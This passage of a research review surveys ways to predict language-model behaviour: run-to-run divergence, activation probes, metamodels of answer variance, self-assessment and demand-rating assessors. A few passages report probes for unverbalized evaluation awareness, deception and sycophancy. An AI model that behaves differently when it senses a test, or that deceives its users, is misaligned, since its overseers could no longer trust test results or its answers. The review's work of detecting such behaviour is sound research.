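Even the doubling example has predictable features. For almost every starting number, about half of the numbers in a long sequence are below 0.5, although knowing the starting number to six decimal places is not enough to predict the fortieth number. The averaging loop also has a predictable feature. When its settings are just past the point where a repeating text is possible, the loop stays close to that text for a while before moving on. Jones forecast how long this would take, and was right to within one cycle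 in 42 of 48 cases.

Yuan and colleagues found the same contrast in ordinary generation, where accuracy on MATH500 was fairly stable although nearly all the texts diverged. They also ran the models on AIME'24 with random sampling and averaged 64 runs per problem. These averages show that rounding has little effect on how often the model succeeds, although it can change whether a single run does. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points across six set-ups, compared with 9.2 points for single greedy runs across twelve.

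An average over many problems can still hide changes in individual answers, as it does when researchers reword questions. Jones measured these changes by running 256 school mathematics problems in batches of 16 and then of 8. With ordinary greedy reasoning, 2.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's final answers changed between the two runs. With Soft Thinking, a method that feeds back averages much as Jones's loop does, 21% changed, though the model solved fewer than a third of the problems that way.

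Three reasoning models that sampled their tokens changed between 10% and 22% of their answers between runs. None of these changes came on the 477 problems where the model finished within its token limit in both runs, which suggests that they came mostly from answers the limit had cut short. But one of the models still changed 17% of its answers when Jones gave it a higher limit, so the rate for reasoning that runs to completion remains uncertain.

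Random sampling also makes chaos less important. At a temperature of 1, random draws make most runs diverge within a few tokens, long before rounding has much effect. The model would refuse the locked-door prompt 50% of the time whether or not its arithmetic was chaotic.

The argument is stronger if it concerns the refusal rate itself. If tiny changes to a prompt made the refusal rate jump unpredictably, a developer couldn't infer the rate for a new prompt from the rates for similar ones, however many runs the tests included. None of the three chaos studies measures whether this happens. Rewording a prompt does sometimes flip individual answers, but the evidence doesn't show that the flips lack any pattern. Simple features of the wording helped Larsen predict which harmful requests would get inconsistent responses, which would be impossible if the flips were completely irregular.

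Jones also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts how accurately a model answers ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B answered 4,000 multiplication problems and was 7.1 points less accurate on the prompts that made its loop chaotic. The gap disappeared when Jones controlled for problem difficulty, and the entropy of the first token alone explained nearly all of it. Labelling a prompt as chaotic added essentially nothing to predictions of accuracy on these problems beyond that entropy, which takes much less compute to measure.

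### Can anyone predict forks from the prompt?

No published study appears to have used the prompt alone to predict where forks will occur. Bigelow and colleagues suggested that a model's hidden activations might reveal forks without compute-intensive resampling, but left the idea to future work.

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple predictors that read a model's activations, to estimate Llama-3.2 3B's outcome distribution at each token of an answer. The average error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 when the probes read Llama's own activations, 0.19 when they read those of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, on the same text, and 0.85 when the prediction was always the most common answer. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain information about its possible outcomes that is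 harder to get from the text alone.

These probes read the answer as the model writes it, so they can't give a warning before generation begins. The study covered only ten questions, and Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out token positions. If those positions came from the same answers as the training positions, the task was fairly easy, because the outcome distribution often stays almost the same from one token to the next. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts whether an answer is correct from how uncertainty rises and falls during the reasoning, with an AUROC of up to 0.807, but it also requires the text of a run.

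Predicting whether an answer is likely to contain a major fork may make more sense than predicting the fork's exact position from the prompt. Two runs can word their answers differently from the first sentence, so a fork at token 34 of one run may have no counterpart in the other. The type of task gives some indication of whether a major fork is likely, since Bigelow and colleagues found change points in 63% of the answers about last letters and in none of those about coin flips.

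The ordinary variation between runs also limits how common forks can be. Suppose a model refuses a prompt in 1% of sampled runs. Then at most 2% of runs can reach a point where a refusal is as likely as not. If more did, at least half of them would go on to refuse, and the overall rate would be above 1%. A prompt with little variation between runs therefore can't have frequent major forks when sampled at the same settings. If the refusal rate is instead 50%, each run must become committed to refusing or not refusing at some point, but we can't tell from the rate whether this happens at a single token or gradually over a hundred.

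One could try to train a predictor to make that distinction from the prompt alone. Testing it would require fork analyses for many prompts, including some held back from training. At the $2 per answer that Bigelow and colleagues paid, analysing one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would cost about $2,000.

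## Predictions read from the model before it answers

When a language model reads a prompt, it assigns a probability to each of the prompt's tokens and computes a full set of activations. Researchers have used both to predict what the model will do, along with its answer to a separate question about how likely it is to succeed. These predictions take much less compute than running the model repeatedly, especially for models that reason at length.

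### How surprising the prompt is

A model computes next-token probabilities at every position, including positions inside the prompt, where the next token is already known. The surprisal of a token t_i is the same measure of surprise that entropy averages, here in bits:

−log₂ P(t_i | the tokens before it).

A token with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. An unusual phrase produces a spike in surprisal, and the model may also be more likely to misinterpret it.

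In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025) tested this idea on five sets of sentences with idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government). They measured the surprisal of each token and the entropy of the model's prediction at each position. A third measure captured how much each token helped to predict the next one, and a fourth combined surprisal with a penalty for predictions spread over many tokens. A small classifier then used the average and maximum of each measure to predict whether the model would misinterpret the sentence.

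Mi and colleagues compared the fuller set of measures with simpler summaries, such as the average log-probability of the sentence. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of errors that get a warning. On the hardest datasets, the simple summaries had an F1 of 0 for several of the larger models, meaning they never correctly flagged an error. The fuller set did better on every dataset, and the gains were largest for models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

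F1 makes these gains hard to interpret because it depends on how common errors are. A classifier that flags every sentence has an F1 of 0.67 if the model is wrong half the time, but only 0.18 if it is wrong 10% of the time. Small models make more errors, which could explain part of their advantage. An F1 of 0 may only mean that the warning threshold was too high. The method needs probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which a company's interface may not return, but it doesn't need access to activations.

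### How to build a linear probe

Researchers build a probe, which predicts a target property from a model's activations, in four steps:

1. They give the model a large number of prompts and record its activations at the last token of each. A token's activations can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last position is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt.
2. They run the model on each prompt, ideally many times, and label the prompt with the share of runs that have the target property.
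3. They fit weights that predict the label from the activations.
4. They test the predictions on prompts that played no part in the first three steps.

The simplest way to fit the weights is to average the activations separately for the prompts that the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The probe is the direction from the average for wrong answers to the average for correct ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 3) for correct answers and (1, −1) for wrong ones. The direction is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint between the averages is (2.5, 1). A new prompt's score is its distance from the midpoint along this direction. A prompt with activations (3.5, 2) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.4, so it lies on the side of the correct answers.

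Models have thousands of activations at each layer, and a probe with a weight for each one can fit the noise in its training data. Many researchers therefore penalize large weights, using logistic regression for yes-or-no labels and ridge regression for rates. They usually fit a probe at every layer and keep the best one. They have to choose it on separate data, because the best of thirty or forty layers will look good partly by luck.

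The number of runs limits how accurate the labels are. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 5 runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 11 for 20 runs and 7 for 50. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) used 20 runs per question at a temperature of 1.

A probe trained on one run per prompt can't show whether the model's success on a prompt varies between runs. If the probe gives each prompt in a group a 50% chance of success, the model may succeed half the time on every prompt, or always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest. The forecast is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but outcomes vary between runs only in the first. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by running each prompt repeatedly, and can then train a probe to predict the variation itself.

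### Correctness from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built difference-of-means probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on trivia questions and then tested it on other kinds of question without retraining. The two baselines were the model's own stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and an assessor that saw only a numerical representation of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

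| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The assessor did slightly better on trivia, but the probe usually transferred better to new subjects. There were exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, whose stated confidence beat the probe on simple arithmetic, at 0.913 to 0.835. The probe's performance was already robust with 160 training questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540.

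Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe does not transfer to mathematical reasoning. It does well on sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty is probably with problems that take several steps. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset, including GSM8K, generally predicted success reasonably well. The activations therefore contain some information about success on these multi-step problems, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

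Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest probe scores. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" clustered at the low end. The probe's direction could reflect the model's confidence, but could also partly reflect how famous the person is. Each label came from a single answer at temperature zero, so the study doesn't show whether the probe can predict variation between runs.

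### Longer reasoning weakens the signal

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics and programming problems. They labelled each problem using 50 runs for the smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning. They compared the probes with two baselines, one using only the words in the problem and the other only its length.

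The probes did well on some models that don't reason at length. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at temperature zero, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for predictions based on the words and 0.61 for predictions based on length. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, length alone scored 0.73, higher than the linear probe's 0.68.

With GPT-OSS-20B, the target was whether the most common of five answers was correct:

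| Reasoning level | Success | Linear probe (AUROC) | Nonlinear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it got more answers right, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. The size of the drop is uncertain because these AUROCs are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of those at the high level. With so few failures, the AUROC of a predictor that guessed at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 on that set, enough to move the average by 0.07. A separate test on 2,975 problems from a school mathematics contest gives better evidence of a decline. The rank correlation between predicted and measured success rates fell from 0.58 at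 the low level to 0.50 and then 0.40 as reasoning increased.

Part of the decline may reflect which failures remain. Going from low to high reasoning removes 54 of every 134 failures, and these may be mostly on problems that the probe had already ranked as hard. The AUROC is the average, over all failures, of the share of successes that the probe ranks as safer. The overall average was 0.78, so if the 54 failures that disappeared averaged 0.95, the other 80 averaged (134 × 0.78 − 54 × 0.95)/80 = 0.67. The AUROC could therefore fall by 0.11 even if the probe's forecasts stayed the same.

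The outcome may also depend on what happens after the prediction is made. A model that answers in one word has done nearly all its computation by the end of the prompt, but a model that writes thousands of tokens can make or correct a mistake at any point. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to act or hold back. Before the reasoning, the model's activations predicted its decision little better than the input text did. After the reasoning, they predicted it very well, but by then a probe may only be detecting what the model has written. On a logic task in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), the prompt alone predicted little beyond the difficulty of the question, and the first tokens of reasoning predicted more. Levy and colleagues found something similar when they added the reasoning from one run to their predictor.

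Lugoloobi and colleagues explain the decline differently. Probes predicted how difficult students find a problem, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 across reasoning levels. With more reasoning, output length correlated more closely with this human difficulty, and they argue that it became unrelated to the model's own chance of failure. But they also report that longer outputs succeeded less often, so length still seems to be a sign of failure.

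A nonlinear probe can find patterns that a linear one misses. For example, if a model succeeds when two activations are both positive or both negative, and fails when their signs differ, no weighted sum of the two can separate success from failure. Lugoloobi and colleagues used a small neural network with 256 hidden units as a probe. At the high reasoning level, this probe recovered most of the lost AUROC, reaching 0.76, which suggests the information is still there in a more complicated form.

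Other results weaken the evidence for this recovery. The nonlinear probe was slightly worse than the linear one at the medium level, and on programming problems at all three levels. For success rates on the contest problems, its correlation at the high level was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. That comparison may be unfair to the nonlinear probe, which had hundreds of thousands of weights to fit and only 640 training problems.

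Even imperfect probes can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them on a set of competition mathematics problems to choose among GPT-OSS-20B's three reasoning levels and two smaller models for each problem. This matched the accuracy of the high level at about 70% lower cost.

### Forecasting the spread of the answers

*Context--Answer Metamodels* directly addresses how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from one another, which a prediction of correctness doesn't measure. Each answer has its own activations, and averaging them over all the tokens of the answer gives one list of numbers per run. Over several runs of the same prompt, these lists form a cloud of points. A metamodel is a second model that predicts this cloud from the activations on the prompt.

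The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, with 500,000 training prompts from real conversations and four runs of each. The simplest metamodel that predicts a spread assumes the cloud is Gaussian, meaning that it has a single centre and thins out in all directions like a bell curve. One part predicts the centre, and another predicts how wide the cloud is. The table compares the predicted variance with the variance observed across four runs:

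| Test prompts | Rank correlation | Predicted variance ÷ observed variance |
|---|---|---|
| New conversations from the training source | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| WeirdChat (prompts that elicit unexpected behaviour) | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| IFEval (tests of following instructions) | 0.68 | 1.5 |

The metamodel therefore ranks prompts fairly well by how much their answers vary, even on kinds of prompt it has never seen, but it overestimates the variance. A more flexible version that can represent clouds of any shape had correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 and also overestimated the variance.

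Some overestimation is expected, because training favours the width that gives the best overall forecast of where answers will fall, and that width has to allow for errors in the predicted centre too. If the true variance is 1 and the predicted centre has an average squared error of 0.5, the best forecast has a variance of 1.5, of which 0.5 comes from the metamodel's own error.

Four runs per prompt also give a noisy estimate of the variance, which lowers the correlation for any predictor. The metamodel may therefore rank prompts better than it appears to. Training the metamodel with more runs helped it predict the centre, but eight runs were enough for most of that gain.

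Activations can vary even when the behaviour of interest does not. Two refusals with different wording produce different activations, but a developer who cares only about whether the model refuses would see no variation. Answer length also affects the variance, because an average over a thousand tokens fluctuates less than an average over five. A metamodel could therefore rank prompts fairly well just by predicting which ones get short answers, so a forecast of answer length would be a useful baseline.

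The Gaussian version also cannot represent a cloud with two clumps, which the locked-door prompt probably produces if half the answers are refusals. A Gaussian would put its centre in the gap between them. The flexible version can represent both clumps. But when the researchers used the forecasts to predict behaviours on WeirdChat, such as deception or unsafe advice, neither version was consistently better than a forecast of the centre alone. The centre-only forecast did outperform a direct prediction from the prompt's activations on all four groups of behaviours, in some cases only slightly.

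The results also depend on the model. For Gemma 4, the Gaussian metamodel's variance ranking had a correlation close to zero with the actual ranking, because training led it to predict the same width for every prompt. The flexible version reached about 0.37. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the variance of Qwen3.5's answers almost as well as Qwen3.5's own activations did, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.83. Much of the useful information therefore seems to concern the prompt and to be available to any model that processes it.

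### Asking the model to predict its own success

The easiest method is to ask the model whether it can solve a problem before it tries. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let models either solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

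Untrained models tended to overestimate their own ability. On mathematics, the four Qwen3 models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "solve" and the F1 for "pass on". That is little better than always choosing "solve", which scores 0.45 if 82% of questions are solvable.

Yang and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct decision and penalising each wrong one. The trained model writes a short rationale and then decides. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, it did better than methods that need complete answers:

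| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best untrained method that uses only the question | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy over five answers | 0.75 |
| Lowest token probability in one answer | 0.76 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.78 |
| Self-assessment after reinforcement learning | 0.80 |

The improvement probably doesn't come mainly from the model solving part of the problem before it decides. The rationale and decision take about 151 tokens, which could allow this, but models that had to give their decision first did about as well. In a separate comparison, averaged over three training runs, reinforcement learning scored 0.85 and a probe 0.71. All methods did worse on science questions, where reinforcement learning scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

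Training a model to assess itself can damage the ability it is assessing. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output only the decision, average performance on mathematics fell to about a third of its original level. The decisions could be wrong because they described the model as it was before training. Reinforcement learning left performance roughly unchanged. A probe avoids the problem because it reads the model without changing it, and a developer can add one without repeating earlier safety tests.

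### What the predictor may be reading

A probe that predicts success may be responding only to a question's topic or difficulty, not to anything specific to the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a badly designed test can cause this. If the easy questions are all about old events and the hard ones about events after the model's training ended, a probe can score well just by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The remedy is to include obscure old questions that the model also gets wrong, and to compare the probe with a classifier given only simple features of the prompt, such as its length, topic and the year it mentions.

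Such baselines can be hard to beat. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that follow from a set of premises. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new data better than every probe that read the model before it answered. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the benefit of using activations look about three times as large.

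Poor labels can also create a false signal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* first marked conclusions as correct if they contained the right keywords, which gave a success rate of 15.7%. When two other language models marked them more strictly, the rate fell to 5.5% and different predictors performed best. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a further check, which is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. A probe that still does well is flexible enough to fit almost any labels.

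If the only aim is prediction, it matters less whether the probe detects the model's own weaknesses or just hard questions. A developer who wants to send hard questions to a person doesn't need to know which it detects. But if counting a question's premises predicts the model's behaviour equally well, there is no reason to read the activations. A probe that detects only difficulty also becomes a problem when the link between difficulty and behaviour changes.

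### When the relationship reverses

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe a competition to predict from a model's internals whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem will still succeed after the problem is changed. Their simple probe was right 58.4% of the time at its best layer, compared with 50% for guessing and 69.2% for a classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found that the probe's accuracy averaged 50.1% across all layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen on separate data.

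Ishraq and colleagues entered the competition with a different kind of probe. They had very few problems with known robustness, so they trained the probe to predict how many tokens a model would use on each of 497 other problems. They then classified problems as robust if the predicted reasoning was short. The probe classified 28 of 34 labelled cases from the competition correctly. A baseline that used the length of the problem got 24 right, and one that assigned the same label to every problem for a given model got 18 right.

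The probe ranked these cases with an AUROC of 0.88, but on an older set of mathematics problems its AUROC was 0.35. A score that far below 0.5 means the relationship had reversed, so problems that looked harder were now more likely to be robust. The relationship between robustness and the average surprisal of the prompt's tokens also reversed. Problems with familiar wording were less robust in the competition (an AUROC of 0.36 for predicting robustness) and more robust in the older set (0.68). Flipping the predictions would fix this, but knowing to flip them requires labels from the new set.

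The likely reason is that "robust" meant different things in the two sets. A problem counted as fragile if any one type of change lowered the model's accuracy by at least 25 points. In the competition set, the change that most often made a problem fragile was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, and the model was supposed to notice the contradiction. In the older set, it was usually a rewrite that kept the answer the same.

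The evidence for the probe is weak even within the competition. Ishraq and colleagues chose the rule that easier problems are more robust after looking at the same 34 cases. On the organisers' hidden cases, the probe got 10 of 14 right in the contest for small models and 14 of 21 in the main one. Giving the same answer for every case in a contest would have got 9 and 12 right, respectively.

Probes for other behaviours have similar trouble with new data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used ten probes to predict, just before a model began its reasoning, whether it would write a particular marker. The best had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts. Another scored 0.93 on one set but below 0.5 on WildChat, so a developer who had tested it only on the first set would have greatly overestimated how well it worked on other prompts.

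### Prediction without an explanation

A probe can detect that a model is likely to fail without showing why. Steering, which adds the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs, is one way to test whether the probe has found a cause. If the model uses what the direction represents, the model's behaviour should change. When Ishraq and colleagues steered a model along their difficulty direction, the probe's reading changed in later layers, but the length of the reasoning did not. They tried only one layer and one strength, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

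Steering also failed in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), which studied models that write computer code by repeatedly revising a draft. Probes on these drafts could tell working code from faulty code, but no more reliably than the model's own token probabilities. One model solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when steered towards "correct" and 5 when steered in the opposite direction. Steering probably failed because faulty programs need different repairs, and a single direction can't specify which one.

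The best direction for detecting a behaviour may not be the best for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two uses in Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means was better for steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. Failing to steer a behaviour with a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the probe predicts the behaviour poorly.

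Other researchers try to identify the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, to make them easier to interpret. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses these features to predict errors, then checks whether they influence the answer. A circuit is a small part of the network that appears to carry out one task. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that a circuit can change greatly when the examples used to find it are replaced with equivalent ones, and that an explanation can fit the original examples but fail on others.

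A good explanation should predict what happens on new inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) turns this into a test called CHIVE. Its software searches for unexpected behaviour, proposes causes, and edits the prompts to see whether the behaviour changes as each proposed cause implies. For the soup recipe that always comes back in Polish, one possible cause might be the soup's Polish name. If so, the chatbot should reply in English to a request for "beetroot soup" and in Polish to a request for another Polish dish. An interpretability method is useful on this test if it helps someone make such predictions.

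*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reports that the interpretability techniques tested in CHIVE did not improve AI agents' predictions of how a model would respond to edited prompts. No 2026 study appears to have shown that features or circuits predict behaviour on unseen prompts better than a simple probe. The olympiad competition could have produced such a result, but Ishraq and colleagues decided against using sparse autoencoders because 34 labelled cases are too few for a search through thousands of features.

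## Predictors trained on a model's past behaviour

An assessor is a program that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, based on the model's record on earlier questions. To build one, a developer gives the model several thousand questions, marks its answers, and trains the assessor to predict the marks from the questions alone. The assessor doesn't need activations or token probabilities, so it works even for a model available only through a chat window. It can also make its prediction before the model runs, so the system can send questions the model will probably get wrong to a better model or to a person.

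An assessor's accuracy depends heavily on how it represents a question. A common choice is an embedding of the whole text, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues combined four kinds of embedding with three kinds of classifier and trained assessors for 41 language models, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. The training data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. On new questions from the same test, most assessors did about as well as guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and different pairs did best there.

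### Scoring the model and the assessor together

A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so Pacchiardi and colleagues score each model together with its assessor, using an accuracy-rejection curve. The system rejects the questions to which the assessor assigns the lowest predicted chance of success, and the curve plots the model's accuracy on the rest against the rejection rate.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. The assessor ranks the questions from most to least likely to be answered correctly. In that order, the answers are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

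| Questions the system answers | Rejection rate | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0% | 6 | 60% |
| Top eight | 20% | 6 | 75% |
| Top six | 40% | 5 | 83% |
| Top three | 70% | 3 | 100% |

The predictably valid region is the largest share of questions that the system can answer while keeping its error rate within a chosen limit. In this example, the region is 60% of the questions for a limit of 20% errors, and 30% for a limit of 10%. For a model that always fails, the region is empty at any limit below 100%, however good its assessor is. (The risk-coverage curves in the next section plot the same trade-off in terms of errors.)

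A less accurate model can have a larger region in which users can rely on its answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is right 66% of the time and another that is right only 50% of the time but has a much better assessor. When users can tolerate few errors, the second system has the larger region because its assessor can pick out the questions that the system will get right.

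A pair can also get a high joint score with a useless assessor. If a model is right 85% of the time and the limit is 20% errors, the system can answer everything and the region covers 100% of the questions, even if the assessor guesses at random. The leading pairs in PredictaBoard all contained models from the top quarter by accuracy. Stricter limits test the assessor better. The most accurate model was right 75% of the time, and the regions shrank drastically when the limit fell from 20% to 10%. At limits below 5%, they were close to zero for every pair, so none of these assessors could identify a useful set of questions on which errors are rare.

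### Rating what a question demands

An embedding mostly captures what a question is about, which may have little to do with how hard it is. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in Nature, describes questions by the abilities and knowledge they require. The method has three steps:

1. **Rate the questions.** GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge such as natural science. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A further rating, from 0 to 100, describes how hard the answer is to guess.
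2. **Infer the model's abilities.** The model answers the rated questions. For each scale, the researchers calculate its success rate at every level and fit an S-shaped curve. The level at which the model succeeds half the time is its ability on that scale, and the 18 abilities make up its profile.
3. **Predict success on a new question.** GPT-4o rates the new question. One can then compare the ratings with the profile, or give them to an assessor trained on the model's earlier results.

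A preprint with the same title, also by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives an example of a rating. In a well-known psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker is asked where Sally will look for it. This question may score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The scales for unusualness and volume account for causes of success and failure other than ability. A model may answer a familiar question correctly because it saw the answer in training. It may fail an exercise of ten easy sums because of a single slip. If it gets each sum right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right only 82% of the time. *Scales++* (2025) leaves out these two scales and uses the other 16 to choose small sets of test questions that make evaluation cheaper.

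Most questions place several demands on a model at once, which complicates the second step. A model might fail a question with a low rating for logic because the question requires advanced chemistry. To limit this problem, Zhou and colleagues calculate the success rate at each level of a scale using only questions rated no higher than that level on every other scale.

The profile can explain why two benchmarks meant to measure mathematical reasoning could lead people to opposite conclusions about the same model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only level 2 and level 1 respectively, and the model gets 90.5% of the set right. Many questions in the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, require level 4 or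 5, and its accuracy there is 13.3%.

To be useful as explanations, the ratings need to make sense to people. Five people rated a sample of questions, discussed their differences and agreed on a final set of ratings. GPT-4o's agreement with the final set averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the five people before their discussion was slightly lower, at 0.83.

### Results on new tasks and benchmarks

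Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 language models with 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The models' accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, to forecast success from the 19 ratings. They compared it with two other assessors, a random forest that used embeddings of the text and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC, with more accurate language models weighted more heavily.

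| Test questions | Demand ratings | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The demand ratings predict success no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. They are also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, the average gap between the forecast probability of success and the actual success rate was 0.04 for the demand ratings, 0.11 for the embeddings and 0.12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Training the random forest on the ratings took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on one GPU for the fine-tuned Llama. The four seconds don't include the time GPT-4o needs to rate the questions. GPT-4o also has to rate every new question, so forecasting whether a small model will answer correctly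 may cost more than running the model.

The high scores on familiar tasks are partly due to mixing benchmarks of different difficulty. GPT-4o answered 98.9% of one benchmark's questions correctly and 27.2% of another's, so an assessor can do well just by recognising which benchmark a question comes from. If a model answers 95% of the questions in one benchmark correctly and 35% in another of the same size, an assessor that gives every question its benchmark's average has an AUROC of 0.83, even though it can't distinguish between questions from the same benchmark. PredictaBoard's assessors couldn't use differences between benchmarks when tested on MMLU-Pro alone, which may be one reason their scores were lower.

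Recognising a benchmark doesn't help when the benchmark is new, and the embedding assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o fell to 0.40. The score may be below 0.5 partly because of how the test works. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average success rate in the remaining training data. An assessor that had learned nothing useful would therefore forecast slightly more success on a held-out hard benchmark than on a held-out easy one, and its AUROC over all the benchmarks together would be below 0.5. The assessor also used GloVe, an old type of embedding that gives each word the same list of numbers whatever its context, and newer embeddings might have done better. The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama is therefore better evidence for the demand ratings.

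Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure probably comes from the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.82 respectively. AUROC also differs from accuracy, which is the share of forecasts that are correct. Always predicting success would be correct for 71% of GPT-4o's answers but would give an AUROC of only 0.5.

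Reasoning models were harder to predict on new benchmarks. The AUROC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, and that for the largest DeepSeek reasoning model fell from 0.84 to 0.70. Zhou and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some benchmarks combine demands in ways that are rare in the assessor's training data. The set also contains few questions that are hard enough for the best models, which still succeed fairly often at level 5. The shortage of hard questions is probably a bigger problem for today's models, which are much stronger than o1. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10, which would require harder questions.

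### Predicting whether answers will be stable

Descriptions of a prompt seem to be less useful for predicting whether a model will give the same answer each time than for predicting whether it will answer correctly. For *Ask Again* (November 2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer sent 200 prompts that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They sent each prompt to each service 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, which gave 60,000 responses. Two responses to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time.

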